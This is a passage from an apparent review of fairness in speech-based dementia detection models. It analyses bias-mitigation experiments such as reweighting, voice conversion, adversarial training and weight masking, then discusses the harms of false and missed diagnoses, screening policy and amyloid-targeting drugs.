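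Adding the multilingual volunteers back to the training data will require a change to how participants are labelled. When a participant had a MoCA score, the researchers used it to set the training label. A score of 17 or less meant dementia, 18 to 25 meant MCI, and anything higher meant healthy. Under that rule, 95 of the 200 healthy volunteers from the community centres would be labelled as impaired, and the next model would be trained on those errors. The team plans to add the RUDAS and the MCE to its labelling procedure. Based on the Yorkshire results, either test would mislabel at most seven of these volunteers.

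## Experiments in reducing the gaps

Developers can try to correct unequal accuracy by changing the recordings before training, the training itself, or how they turn scores into decisions. Haghbin and colleagues tried all three on SpeechCARE-AGF and their Whisper-based model, using the PREPARE recordings. Several corrections raised accuracy for people over 80, where the original gap was largest. Some of these also opened a gap between women and men or left Spanish speakers further behind.

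The rates in these experiments are the same three-way averages as in the audit, so a higher rate doesn't show which kind of error became rarer.

### Adding recordings of under-represented groups

Recruiting more people is slow, so developers often make extra training examples from the recordings they have. Haghbin and colleagues did this for groups that were small or badly served, such as people over 80, graduates and Spanish speakers. The simplest methods shift a recording in time, so that it starts in the middle and wraps round to the beginning, or blank out a band of frequencies or a short stretch of sound. None of these changes adds new speakers or new words.

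The text-to-speech method also creates new words. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama language model to write transcripts for a given diagnosis, age, gender, education and language. A speech synthesiser then read each transcript in a voice copied from a ten-second recording of a real participant with the same diagnosis. But the language model can only imitate the transcripts it was trained on. If few of those came from Spanish speakers with MCI, those speakers' personal habits may appear in all the synthetic transcripts for that group.

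Voice conversion keeps one person's words and replaces the voice with someone else's. To get varied results, the team took three acoustic measurements of each speaker, including shimmer, and paired the speakers to make the total difference within pairs as large as possible. A program called FreeVC then gave each member of a pair the other's voice.

For people over 80, voice conversion worked best in SpeechCARE-AGF, raising the average rate from 46.2 to 50.0 percent. Time shifting worked best in the Whisper model, raising it from 46.5 to about 50.4 percent. The share of people over 80 with MCI who were labeled correctly rose much more, from 12.2 to 32.2 percent in SpeechCARE-AGF and from 14.4 to 28.9 percent in the Whisper model. The test set had about 18 people in this group, and in a typical run SpeechCARE-AGF labeled six of them correctly, up from two.

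Among people over 80, SpeechCARE-AGF's MCI figure rose by 20 points but the three-way average rose by only 4, so the average for healthy people and people with AD must have fallen from about 63 to 59 percent. Voice conversion also raised the rate for graduates from 45.8 to 49.0 percent in SpeechCARE-AGF, but lowered it from 43.8 to 40.7 percent in the Whisper model. None of the added recordings helped Spanish speakers.

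After voice conversion, the average weight that SpeechCARE-AGF's gate assigned to words rather than sound rose from 53 to 77 percent. Haghbin and colleagues attribute this to the model's flexibility, which let it rely less on the variable voices of older people. The conversion may instead have made sound a worse guide to the diagnosis. The team describes matching voices by diagnosis for text-to-speech but not for voice conversion. It also chose the three measurements because they were closely associated with MMSE scores, so pairing the speakers who differed most on them may often have put a patient's words into a healthy-sounding voice.

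*CoSTA* (2026) describes a system that uses synthetic speech to enlarge AD datasets, and warns that indiscriminate changes to recordings can make detection worse. It also considers making synthetic speech from automatic transcripts, because transcription errors may contain clues to the diagnosis and add variety. This could make detection less fair. If the transcription software makes more errors on certain accents, the synthetic speech would repeat those errors, and a model could learn to treat them as symptoms.

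### Weighting the recordings already in the dataset

Reweighting leaves the recordings alone and changes how much each one counts during training. Its purpose is to break the link between group and diagnosis. For a person in group *a* with diagnosis *y*, the standard weight is the expected frequency of that combination divided by its observed frequency:

*w*(*a*, *y*) = P(*a*) P(*y*) / P(*a*, *y*).

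The expected frequency is how often a combination of group and diagnosis would appear in the dataset if the two were unrelated. Training multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the weight, so mistakes on rare combinations are penalized more.

The Pitt recordings that Gulzar and colleagues used, in which most of the older speakers were patients, make a convenient example.

| Speakers | Number | Expected number | Weight |
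|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, patients | 104 | 85 | 0.82 |
| Over 65, healthy | 36 | 55 | 1.53 |
| 65 or younger, patients | 35 | 54 | 1.54 |
| 65 or younger, healthy | 54 | 35 | 0.65 |

Before weighting, 74 percent of the older speakers and 39 percent of the younger ones were patients. After weighting, 61 percent of each group were patients, so an old-sounding voice no longer helps a model predict the diagnosis.

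Weighting cannot correct for a combination of language and diagnosis that has no speakers. PREPARE contains no healthy Mandarin speakers, so the formula would reduce each Mandarin recording to about an eighth of its normal weight, but every Mandarin speaker in the training data would still have MCI. As expected, none of the corrections changed the near-perfect but meaningless rates for Mandarin.

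Of the methods that Haghbin and colleagues tested individually, reweighting gave the most consistent gains. It raised the rate for people over 80 from 46.2 to 59.4 percent in SpeechCARE-AGF. If nothing else had changed, the model would have correctly labeled about seven more of the 18 people with MCI. The researchers also tried adjusting the weights during training to emphasize any combination of group and diagnosis that the model was getting wrong, but they identify fixed weights as the better method.

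Reweighting by gender raised the rate for women from 57.7 to 72.0 percent and the rate for men from 57.2 to 62.1 percent, widening the gap from 0.5 to 9.9 percentage points. Both groups did better, so a clinic would gain nothing by returning to the original model just for its more equal results. But the wider gap violates equal opportunity, the criterion the researchers were trying to satisfy.

The standard formula doesn't favour women, since it leaves the total weight of each sex and each diagnosis unchanged. The three-way average may exaggerate the effect, because MCI is the smallest of the three categories and a rise of 14 points for women could come entirely from the model recognising MCI in 43 more of every 100 women who have it. The gender results don't separate the three diagnoses, so it isn't clear whether the improvement was in healthy women or in patients.

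### Why did weighting by language help older people?

The table compares the Whisper model's results when weighting by the trait in question (age for people over 80, gender for women and men, and so on) with its results when weighting by language alone.

| Group | Before | Weighted by that trait | Weighted by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 46.5% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Women | 60.2% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
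| Men | 60.4% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Graduates | 43.8% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Spanish speakers | 47.9% | 53.6% | 53.6% |

Weighting by language worked slightly better for older people than weighting by age, and slightly better for graduates than weighting by education. If reweighting worked mainly by breaking the link between a particular trait and the diagnosis, the choice of trait should have made more difference.

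The gain may come from reducing the influence of the Mandarin recordings. Weighting by language does this and makes each English or Spanish speaker with MCI count about 15 percent more on average. Training then puts more emphasis on what MCI sounds like in those languages, which could help every group whose MCI is poorly recognised. Haghbin and colleagues could test this by removing the Mandarin recordings and retraining the original model. If most of the gain appeared without any weights, the problem would have been the composition of the dataset, not how the model handled older people.

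### Hiding the group from the model

Adversarial training tries to remove information about the group from the model's internal representation of a speaker. The model turns a recording into a list of numbers, *z*. One classifier uses *z* to predict the diagnosis, while a second, the adversary, uses it to predict the speaker's group. The network that produces *z* learns to help the first classifier and hinder the second by minimising

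*L*<sub>diagnosis</sub> − λ *L*<sub>group</sub>,

where each *L* measures a classifier's errors and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The adversary keeps trying to reduce its own errors. A component called a gradient reversal layer makes this contest possible in a single training run. Whenever the adversary finds a useful clue to the speaker's age, for example, the layer reverses the correction that it sends back, so that the network weakens the clue.

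Haghbin and colleagues applied this to gender, age, education and language separately and found that the main gaps changed little. They had tested λ from 0.025 to 0.3 and chosen 0.05 as the best compromise with accuracy, so the penalty was light. In SpeechCARE-AGF, the gate moved slightly towards sound, to 54 percent. The researchers suspect that a speaker's words reveal age and language more readily than the voice does.

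A heavier penalty can also make a system worse at its main task. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested penalty values from 0.2 to 5 on a system that recognises individual speakers. At the strongest setting, a simple classifier identified gender with 67 percent accuracy, down from about 90 percent without the penalty. The AUC for recognising speakers also fell, from 0.83 at the weakest setting to 0.62 at the strongest. The penalty had little effect on age or accent, which were already hard to detect without it. Only 5 percent of the speakers were seniors, so the experiment provides little evidence about hiding age in the voices of people who might have dementia.

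Olijslager and colleagues also checked the embeddings with a small neural network, which could still detect some demographic information even when the penalty was strong. An adversary may fail during training because it is too weak, so checking whether the information is gone requires training new classifiers to detect it.

The same features of speech may also reflect both identity and illness. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) uses an adversary to hide who is speaking while keeping the rhythm and melody that may indicate dementia. It notes that traces of identity can remain where the two overlap, and adds noise to the representation according to how much each part reveals about rhythm and melody. Age would probably be harder to hide than identity, since ageing and AD both slow speech.

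Results for other conditions are more favourable. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, treated men and women as separate domains when detecting depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Their F1 score rose by up to 13.3 points. The score measures detection, not the gap between men and women, and that gap can widen while the score improves, as it did with reweighting. *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training* (2026) uses adversarial training to transfer AD detection from one collection of recordings to another. This goal differs from equal accuracy, though the two coincide when a group's recordings come mostly from one collection.

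### A text model for Spanish

SpeechCARE-AGF normally analyses transcripts in every language with one multilingual network. For Spanish speakers, Haghbin and colleagues replaced that network with SpanBERTa, which was trained only on Spanish text, and fine-tuned it on 225 Spanish recordings. The average rate for Spanish speakers rose from 44.5 to 53.3 percent, the largest gain for Spanish from any method in this model.

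Perhaps ten of the Spanish speakers in the test set had MCI, so two or three more correct MCI labels could account for the whole improvement. The result is still promising for a text model, because most of these people were only reading sentences aloud. The Whisper model can't use SpanBERTa, since it processes sound and text together, but reweighting gave it almost the same final rate, 53.6 percent.

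### Separate thresholds after training

Developers can also change how they interpret a model's scores without retraining the model. Haghbin and colleagues used a validation set of 329 people to fit a curve for each group and diagnosis that converts scores into probabilities. They then chose thresholds that brought each group's true and false positive rates as close as possible to the average across groups.

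In the Whisper model, this method raised the rate for people over 80 from 46.5 to 59.3 percent, more than reweighting by age did. But it lowered the rate for the youngest group to 68.3 percent, compared with about 77 to 83 percent for younger people before any correction. Such losses are likely because the method minimises the distance from the average, so a point lost by the best-served group can count as much as a point gained by the worst-served one.

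Small numbers are a problem here too. If the validation set resembles the test set, it includes about 14 people over 80 with MCI, and a curve and threshold fitted to so few people may not suit others in the group. This could be why the results were uneven. The thresholds raised the rate for men in the Whisper model by less than a point, had no measurable effect for Spanish speakers and lowered the rate for graduates in SpeechCARE-AGF.

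The output can also be adjusted by estimating how much the speaker's gender alone contributes to a prediction and subtracting that amount. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) applies this method to interviews from a depression dataset and reports fairer and more accurate results. Subtracting a fixed amount for each gender would be the same as moving each gender's threshold, so it couldn't raise a lower AUC in one group.

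### Combining the methods

For SpeechCARE-AGF, the combination that Haghbin and colleagues recommend is voice conversion for people over 80 together with reweighting by age.

| Group | Before | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 46.2% | 61.4% |
| Graduates | 45.8% | 62.4% |
| Women | 57.7% | 69.9% |
| Men | 57.2% | 62.3% |
| English speakers | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Spanish speakers | 44.5% | 43.2% |

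Most of the improvement for people over 80 comes from reweighting, which reached 59.4 percent without the synthetic voices. The average false positive rate for this group also fell, from 25.0 to 22.6 percent, so the improvement didn't come at the expense of more false positives. Graduates gained 17 points from a correction aimed at age, compared with 7 from reweighting by education, which again suggests that the benefit extends beyond the targeted group.

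Spanish speakers did not benefit, and the gap between English and Spanish grew from 12 points to 23, although according to the paper's abstract the combination produced some of the strongest reductions in unfairness across subgroups. The shift from sound to words may be partly responsible, because SpeechCARE-AGF's transcripts are much less accurate in Spanish. In the Yorkshire studies, too, text models gave multilingual speakers far more false alarms than sound models did. A correction that makes a model rely on words could therefore help older English speakers but harm people who speak another language.

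Haghbin and colleagues don't report adding the Spanish text model to this combination, though that would be an obvious next experiment. For the Whisper model, they found that combinations were no better than reweighting by language alone, and sometimes worse.

All these gains could be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried about ten methods on each model and reported the best in each category. If ten methods had no real effect and chance typically moved each result by 4 points, the best of them would still appear to gain about 6. If the researchers chose the best methods by their test results, the smaller improvements, such as the 4 points from voice conversion, may not reappear with new speakers. The gains of 13 to 15 points for people over 80 are harder to explain by chance.

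### Deleting the weights that respond to gender

In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues looked for the individual weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that respond to a speaker's gender, and set them to zero. They used BERT, a language network that processes transcripts, not audio.

The first step was to check whether the model worked equally well for men and women in two English-language collections. The Pitt corpus supplied one transcript from each of 290 people. The Carolinas Conversation Collection, in which older people talk about their health and lives, supplied 394 transcripts from 70 people. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages the positive predictive value over different levels of sensitivity.

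| Collection | Gap between men and women, all data | Gap, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Carolinas | 0.152 | 0.102 |

The gaps in the full data are hard to interpret because the AUPRC depends on how common dementia is. In the Pitt data, 69 percent of the women and 62 percent of the men had dementia, so even random guessing would produce a gap of about 0.07. The balanced versions remove this problem, so the gaps that remain are better evidence of a real difference.

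Sheng and colleagues call this difference confounding by gender, but gender no longer predicts the diagnosis in balanced data, so the model can't learn to use it as a shortcut. The gap could instead mean that dementia is harder to detect from the words of one sex, or that the few men in these collections were unusual. The Carolinas data contain only 29 transcripts from men with dementia. The reported significance tests also treat 15 training runs on the same people as separate evidence.

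The researchers then created real confounding on purpose. They kept half of the speakers female and half with dementia, but varied the ratio

α = P(dementia | woman) / P(dementia | man).

In training data with α = 0.2, one in six women and five in six men have dementia. A model can do well on such data by associating masculine language with dementia. The test data had the opposite ratio, α = 5, so this shortcut would lead to wrong answers. Few clinics would see such a reversal, but it makes any reliance on gender easy to detect.

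To find the weights to delete, the Extended Confounding Filter first trains BERT to detect dementia and saves the trained model. It then trains the same network to recognise gender and records how much each weight changes, using only healthy people's transcripts so that signs of dementia don't interfere. The 15 percent of weights that change most in each part of the network are presumably the ones most involved in recognising gender, so the filter sets them to zero in the saved dementia model.

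An older version of this filter altered only the final classification layer and removed too little of the confounding. Sheng and colleagues extended it one layer at a time towards the input. Deleting weights in the upper layers largely preserved dementia detection and sometimes improved it, but deleting them in the lower layers made detection worse, especially in the layer that represents individual words.

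The Dual Filter starts with two identical copies of BERT and trains one to detect dementia and the other to recognise gender. It then lists the weights that changed most in each copy. The researchers can delete the weights on both lists, those that appear only on the gender list, or the whole gender list. This takes only two training runs, whereas the Extended Confounding Filter has to retrain for each additional layer.

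In the Pitt data with α = 0.2, deleting 10 percent of the network's weights, all from the overlap between the two lists, reduced the difference in false positive rates between men and women from 22 to 3 percentage points. The AUPRC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. Deleting all the weights on the gender list harmed dementia detection more. In a separate comparison with α = 3, the Dual Filter best balanced accuracy and equality on the Pitt data, and the Extended Confounding Filter did on the Carolinas data. Both did better than two existing methods that add small correcting modules to the network.

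The fall from 22 points to 3 is not firmly established. A test set of 150 transcripts with α = 5 has only about 12 from healthy women, so one misclassified transcript changes their false positive rate by 8 points. The test set also needs about 62 transcripts from healthy men, but the Pitt data have only 41, so some must appear more than once. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated sampling produced many duplicates and that the results need confirmation in larger datasets. They also picked the 10 percent setting from a range of results, whereas a developer would have to choose a setting before seeing the test data.

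The deleted weights may also not be specific to gender. Some weights, particularly near the output, may change a lot whatever the network is learning, and these would appear on both lists. A simple control would be to train the second copy on an unrelated label, such as whether a participant's ID number is odd or even, and delete the weights that respond to that label. If the gap shrank just as much, the filter would be working by weakening the model's reliance on its training data in general.

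No one seems to have independently replicated this experiment or Haghbin and colleagues' comparison. The filters also have not been tested on audio, where gender is much more obvious than in a transcript.

### Should the model ignore the speaker's sex?

The case for removing gender information is strongest when a dataset links it to the diagnosis by accident. A model that has learned to associate men with dementia will give misleading results in a clinic where most patients are women. Age can create a similar problem. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) used voice recordings to detect chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that becomes more common with age. When patients and controls were matched for age, models that used only sound had an AUC of 0.717, while models that also used age scored between 0.531 and 0.679. The interval around 0.717 is wide (0.552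 to 0.859), but the direction makes sense because the models with access to age had learned to depend on it, and it no longer distinguished patients from controls.

Removing information about a speaker's sex can also make the voice harder for a model to interpret. An average pitch of 165 hertz, for example, is slightly low for an older woman but slightly high for an older man, and a model can distinguish the two cases only if it has the speaker's sex as an input. AD might also affect men's and women's speech differently. The separate models that He and colleagues trained for men and women can't show whether it does, because the men's model performed no better than chance.

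This question is hard to settle because, in a larger study of Parkinson's disease, balancing the data did not make the results equal. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings of people holding the vowel "ah". All its datasets had equal numbers of men and women and of patients and controls. In the largest, with 690 recordings, the best speech network had an F1 score of 83 percent for women and 54 percent for men.

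But the men in that dataset were on average seven years younger than the women. When the researchers restricted it to people aged 50 to 70 and matched the ages of the two sexes, the scores fell to 61 percent for women and 52 percent for men. The smaller sample may explain some of the fall. Age probably explains some of it too, in which case part of the apparent sex difference was due to age.

Akhaddar and colleagues also trained separate models on men and on women, but none did significantly better than chance for either sex. If the disease had distinct signs in each sex, a model trained only on women should at least work for women. The models hadn't learned to recognise the disease reliably even in the sex they were trained on, though the paper presents the result as a failure to generalise from one sex to the other. Splitting a small dataset by sex leaves each model half the data, which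 is a practical argument against separate detectors for men and women.

Depression presents a similar dilemma. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) notes that depression and cognitive decline can both narrow the range of pitch, weaken the voice and change its quality. Deleting every feature that responds to depression would therefore also remove some signs of cognitive decline. An earlier method by Young and colleagues weighted features differently to reduce the confusion, but it lacked cognitive test scores from the same period. The 2026 study uses assessments of both mood and cognition for the same people, so researchers can look for features that change with only one of them.

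Balancing or reweighting the training data seems a better first step than hiding the speaker's sex from the model. It removes the accidental link between sex and diagnosis but still lets the model compare a woman's pitch with other women's. If a gap remains, developers could test the model with and without the speaker's sex as an input, using the same speakers and reporting missed patients and false alarms separately. Removing that input would be justified if it reduced errors for the sex with the higher error rate, but not if it only made the model equally inaccurate for both.

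## What misdiagnosis does to patients

Most research on speech tools ends with the score, so there is little evidence about how a wrong result affects the person who receives it. Vasallo, Linz and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot study to assess the effect of integrating an automated speech‐based*, came close to following people after the test. For ten weeks they offered a speech test on BrainGuide, an American website about brain health. Of the 416 users who started the test, 154 finished it. The software rated 42 percent of them as high risk, 32 percent as medium and 26 percent as low. Fifty people answered a question about whether they would see a doctor about their memory, and 31 said yes.

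The pilot recorded intentions rather than diagnoses, so it can't show how many of the roughly 65 high-risk results were false alarms. Evidence about harm has to come from other memory tests and from ordinary diagnosis. Some of that evidence should apply to speech tests, because a person who wrongly believes they have dementia will probably react much the same way whether the belief came from a voice recording or a paper test. The error rates don't apply, because they depend on the test and on who takes it. A speech test at home may also be harder on people than a test in a clinic, where someone can explain the result.

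### Distress after a positive test

In the CHOICE trial, researchers in Indiana randomly assigned people aged 65 or over, none with a dementia diagnosis, to a telephone memory test or to no screening. According to the trial's protocol, *The Indiana University Cognitive Health Outcomes Investigation of the Comparative Effectiveness of dementia screening*, people who failed the test would be referred to a local dementia care programme, and the researchers would measure everyone's depression, anxiety and quality of life for a year. Advisory Board (2020), a health care research company, reports results for 1,723 people who were screened and 1,693 who were not. Screening didn't make people more depressed, but it didn't improve their quality of life or reduce their use of hospitals either. *Improving Early Dementia Detection Among Diverse Older Adults With Cognitive Concerns*, which describes what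 is apparently the same trial, adds that anxiety didn't differ between the groups and that the risk of stigma is unknown.

These averages cover everyone in each group, and most people pass a screening test. Suppose 5 percent of the screened group fail and their scores on a 27-point depression scale rise by 4 points, a large change. The whole group's average would rise by only 0.2 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 4, a trial of this size would detect that difference only about one time in three. The results are therefore good evidence that screening doesn't upset most people, but weak evidence about how a false alarm affects those who get one.

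A false positive may go uncorrected because the person never has follow-up tests. The *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025), from the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British governments on screening, reports that American studies suggest few people with a positive result go on to have diagnostic tests. A family doctor who responded to the committee's consultation cited a review by Jin, Li and Theng, who found that fear of the diagnosis, stigma and distress make people reluctant to take part in screening. The same fears could keep someone with a false positive away from the specialist who would clear them. On BrainGuide, 19 of the 50 people who answered didn't say they would see a doctor.

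A false alarm that becomes a diagnosis also has practical consequences. Drivers in Great Britain must report a dementia diagnosis to the licensing agency, and employers and insurers may treat the person differently. Losing a driving licence may be justified for someone who has dementia, but not for a healthy person who was misdiagnosed. A flag from a speech tool shouldn't have these effects by itself, which is one reason to keep flags and diagnoses separate in medical records.

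### Suicide in the months after a diagnosis

Suicide is the gravest harm researchers have linked to a dementia diagnosis. The review *How to Prevent Suicide in Older Patients with a Neurocognitive Disorder* describes Schmutte and colleagues' study of 2.67 million Americans aged 65 and over. *Similarities and differences in the prevalence and risk factors of suicidal behavior* covers an English study based on health records and death registrations. *Suicides in degenerative neurocognitive disorders and traumatic brain injuries* reports figures from Finland and summarises earlier figures from Denmark.

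| Country | Overall risk after a diagnosis | When or for whom risk was higher |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.53 times the general rate in the first year | 3.40 times at ages 65 to 74 |
| England | No significant difference | 6.69 times for people under 65 in the first three months |
| Finland | 1.3 times the expected rate | The first year |
| Denmark | Under 0.8 times in the longer term | About 3 times in the first month |

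The absolute numbers are small. The American study recorded about 26 suicides a year per 100,000 people diagnosed, which is 1.53 times the general rate. About 9 of those 26 are therefore excess deaths, or roughly one extra death a year for every 11,000 people diagnosed.

Between 42 and 48 percent of the American suicides happened in the first 90 days after diagnosis, a quarter of the year, which suggests that receiving the diagnosis contributes to the risk. But people often see a doctor when their lives are already going wrong, and early dementia can bring depression. Some patients in these records may also have had depression that a doctor mistook for dementia, and depression raises the risk of suicide whatever the diagnosis. None of the four studies separates true diagnoses from false ones.

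The shock of a false diagnosis can add to a healthy person's risk even though they don't have the disease. The findings for younger people are the most worrying for speech tools, because dementia is rare before 65, so a larger share of positive results will be wrong, and this age group also seems to be the most vulnerable after a diagnosis. However, all these studies concern diagnoses made by doctors. The risk after a warning from an app could be much lower, or it could be higher if the person reads it alone and never discusses it with anyone.

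### How often ordinary diagnosis is wrong

Alzheimer's disease (AD) is often misdiagnosed even without speech software. Pathologists can check a diagnosis by examining the brain after death. *Characteristics of patients misdiagnosed with Alzheimer’s disease and their medication use* summarises several such studies, in which 12 to 23 percent of patients diagnosed with AD didn't have enough of its characteristic brain damage to explain their dementia. In the most comprehensive study, doctors had recognised AD in 71 to 87 percent of the people who had it, depending on how strict the criteria were, and had correctly ruled it out in only 44 to 71 percent of those who didn't.

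Most patients whose autopsies contradicted an Alzheimer's diagnosis probably had another kind of dementia, such as frontotemporal or vascular dementia, so their doctors were right that they were ill but wrong about the cause. A speech tool that flags a healthy Somali volunteer in Sheffield detects disease in someone who has none. Comparing the tool's 37 percent false alarm rate with the 12 to 23 percent misdiagnosis rate from autopsies therefore does not show that software is about twice as bad as doctors.

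Many patients also have more than one disease. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* reports that 32 to 40 percent of people with a clinical diagnosis of AD also had Lewy body disease, in which another protein builds up in nerve cells. Doctors missed the Lewy bodies in 61 to 85 percent of mixed cases. *Identification of clinical disease trajectories in neurodegenerative disorders with natural language processing* reports that 84 percent of Netherlands Brain Bank donors whose brains showed AD had received that diagnosis in life. But this figure includes donors with only a vague diagnosis, such as "dementia". Many brain donors have also seen specialists for years, so errors may be more common in ordinary practice.

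The worst mistake for the patient is often missing a treatable condition. Depression, drug reactions, nutritional deficiencies and infections can all look like AD. A depressed person misdiagnosed with dementia fears an incurable disease and goes without treatment that could have helped. They may also receive dementia drugs they don't need. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommendation statement *Screening for Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* describes their side effects as small overall but occasionally serious, such as fainting and falls.

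People with Down's syndrome face both missed and false diagnoses of dementia. About a third of adults with the syndrome have dementia in their fifties. In its response to the UK NSC's consultation, the Down's Syndrome Association wrote that early signs of dementia are often attributed to the syndrome itself, so some people are diagnosed very late. It also wrote that some people assume any change must be dementia when the cause is a bereavement, an untreated thyroid condition or hearing loss. The association considers the MMSE unsuitable for people with Down's syndrome, and speech tools trained on other people's voices would probably be no better.

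The same may be true of ethnic minorities. The Yorkshire studies found that paper tests wrongly classify many healthy people from these communities as impaired. In the United States, doctors detect a smaller share of cognitive disorders in older Black adults than in others. A test that suits a group badly can produce both false alarms and missed cases, and people who rarely see a doctor can go undiagnosed however accurate the test is.

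### Women's memory scores can hide the disease

About two thirds of people with AD are women, and women do better than men on verbal memory tests throughout adult life, according to *Sex differences in story recall decline in preclinical Alzheimer's disease*. These tests, which ask people to remember a word list or short story, are central to diagnosing MCI. A woman who starts with a better memory can lose some of it and still score in the normal range. The review *Considerations in Alzheimer’s Disease in Women* reports that women decline faster once they reach the MCI stage.

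The simplest remedy is to compare women with women and men with men. In a hypothetical test, healthy women score half a standard deviation higher than healthy men on average, and the disease lowers everyone's score by two standard deviations. The clinic can set the cut-off at 1.5 standard deviations below the average for everyone together, or below the average for each sex separately.

| | One cut-off for everyone | A cut-off for each sex |
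|---|---|---|
| Female patients found | 58% | 69% |
| Male patients found | 76% | 69% |
| Healthy women flagged | 4% | 7% |
| Healthy men flagged | 10% | 7% |

With one cut-off for both women and men, the test misses Alzheimer's in more women than men and wrongly flags more men than women. Separate cut-offs make the error rates equal, but they also cause more false alarms among women and more missed cases among men than the single cut-off does.

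Separate norms for men and women only work if the disease lowers women's scores, and in its earliest stage it may not. *Cognitively normal women with Alzheimer's disease proteinopathy show relative preservation of memory* reports on 682 people in a Swedish study, 350 of them women, who were grouped by the ratio of amyloid to tau in their spinal fluid. Among people without impairment, men with an abnormal ratio had worse memory than other men, but women with an abnormal ratio remembered as many words as other women. No cut-off on this test could therefore tell which of these women had an abnormal ratio. Among people who already had symptoms, the proteins affected memory similarly in both sexes. Sex-specific norms are therefore a plausible correction at the MCI stage, but clinics would need a different measurement for women without symptoms.

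Because of the delay, women seem to be more ill by the time they are diagnosed. *Sex differences in the relationship of biomarker change to memory decline* concludes that women's disease is more advanced than men's when they are diagnosed with MCI. It cites a study of 349 hospital patients with MCI in which women did worse than men on tests of language and mental speed, although both groups met the criteria for MCI to a similar degree.

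A speech tool could reproduce this problem or reduce it. If clinicians label women as having MCI only when the disease is well advanced, a model trained on those labels will learn to classify women with early disease as healthy, and an audit against the same labels won't reveal the error. But if women's language deteriorates while their memory scores still look normal, a tool that measures language might detect the disease earlier. The transcript models tested on the Pitt recordings missed more men than women, but those patients already had a diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform at this earlier stage.

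### What a missed diagnosis costs

More than half of older adults with dementia in American primary care don't get a formal and timely diagnosis, according to *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*. A person with a diagnosis can get support at home, settle their finances and tell their family what care they want while they still can. But an early diagnosis doesn't guarantee support, which a geriatrician told the UK NSC is often unavailable until there is a crisis.

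A false negative from a screening test leaves most people roughly where they would have been without the test, but it can harm someone who was already worried. For example, a woman who has noticed herself losing words and gets a "low risk" result from a speech test may put off seeing a doctor for a year. Such false reassurance would do the most harm to groups in which the tool has low sensitivity.

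Timely diagnosis matters more now that there are drugs for the early stages of AD. Donanemab and lecanemab are antibodies that remove amyloid from the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved both for MCI and mild dementia due to AD, though agencies elsewhere have reached different decisions, as NEJM Clinician notes. By the time many patients reach a specialist, their impairment is already too severe for these drugs, according to *Performance of Older Adults on the Digital Clock and Recall Test*.

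How much these patients lose depends on how well the drugs work. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino et al., April 2026) combined 17 trials of seven such drugs, with 20,342 participants. After 18 months, treated patients scored 0.11 standard deviations better on a standard cognitive test than patients on placebo. This means a randomly chosen treated patient would outscore a randomly chosen placebo patient about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the drugs had no effect. The effects on daily functioning were between 0.09 and 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the scale.

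The main risk is swelling or bleeding in the brain. For every 1,000 people treated, 107 more had swelling visible on a scan, and 29 more had swelling with symptoms. The drugs didn't increase serious adverse events overall, and the difference in deaths (2 more per 1,000, with an interval from 3 fewer to 11 more) could easily be due to chance. Cochrane, which published the review, cautions that most trials didn't separate swelling and microbleeds that caused symptoms from those visible only on a scan, and that six studies were still under way.

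Nonino and colleagues call the effect on cognition trivial. Their critics object that only two of the 17 trials tested donanemab or lecanemab. Associate Professor Macfarlane argues in Healthed's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review* that failed trials of other drugs are irrelevant to a patient deciding about these two. That seems right for the individual decision, because an average dominated by drugs that don't work will understate the effect of one that does, even if that effect is modest. Deutsches Ärzteblatt (2026) reported in November that lecanemab's effect and safety may last for five years. But most of the trials in the review lasted 18 months, so the five-year claim probably depends on comparisons without a placebo group.

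The harm from a missed diagnosis also depends on where the patient lives. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had rejected both drugs and was still in talks with the manufacturers in July (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*). In October, Spain's health ministry upheld its refusal to fund them (Redacción Médica, 2026, *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer*). An American whose disease a speech tool misses may lose the chance of a treatment with a small average benefit and a real risk. A patient relying on the public health service in England or Spain currently loses little in this respect, because the service wouldn't have paid for the drug.

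### Should everyone be screened?

The official bodies in Britain and the United States aren't convinced that finding dementia early helps people substantially. If it did, a health service might reasonably accept many false alarms.

In November 2025 the UK NSC again recommended against screening the whole population. Its evidence map covers 45 recent studies of screening tests and 51 of treatments, none of which followed people whose MCI was found through population screening. An earlier review for the committee found that most people under 85 with a positive result would not have dementia. The minutes, published by the UK NSC (2026), record considerable concern that a screening programme would do more harm than good while treatment remains so limited. The Alzheimer's Society and Alzheimer's Research UK agreed with the decision but wanted the committee to check for new evidence every year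 instead of every three.

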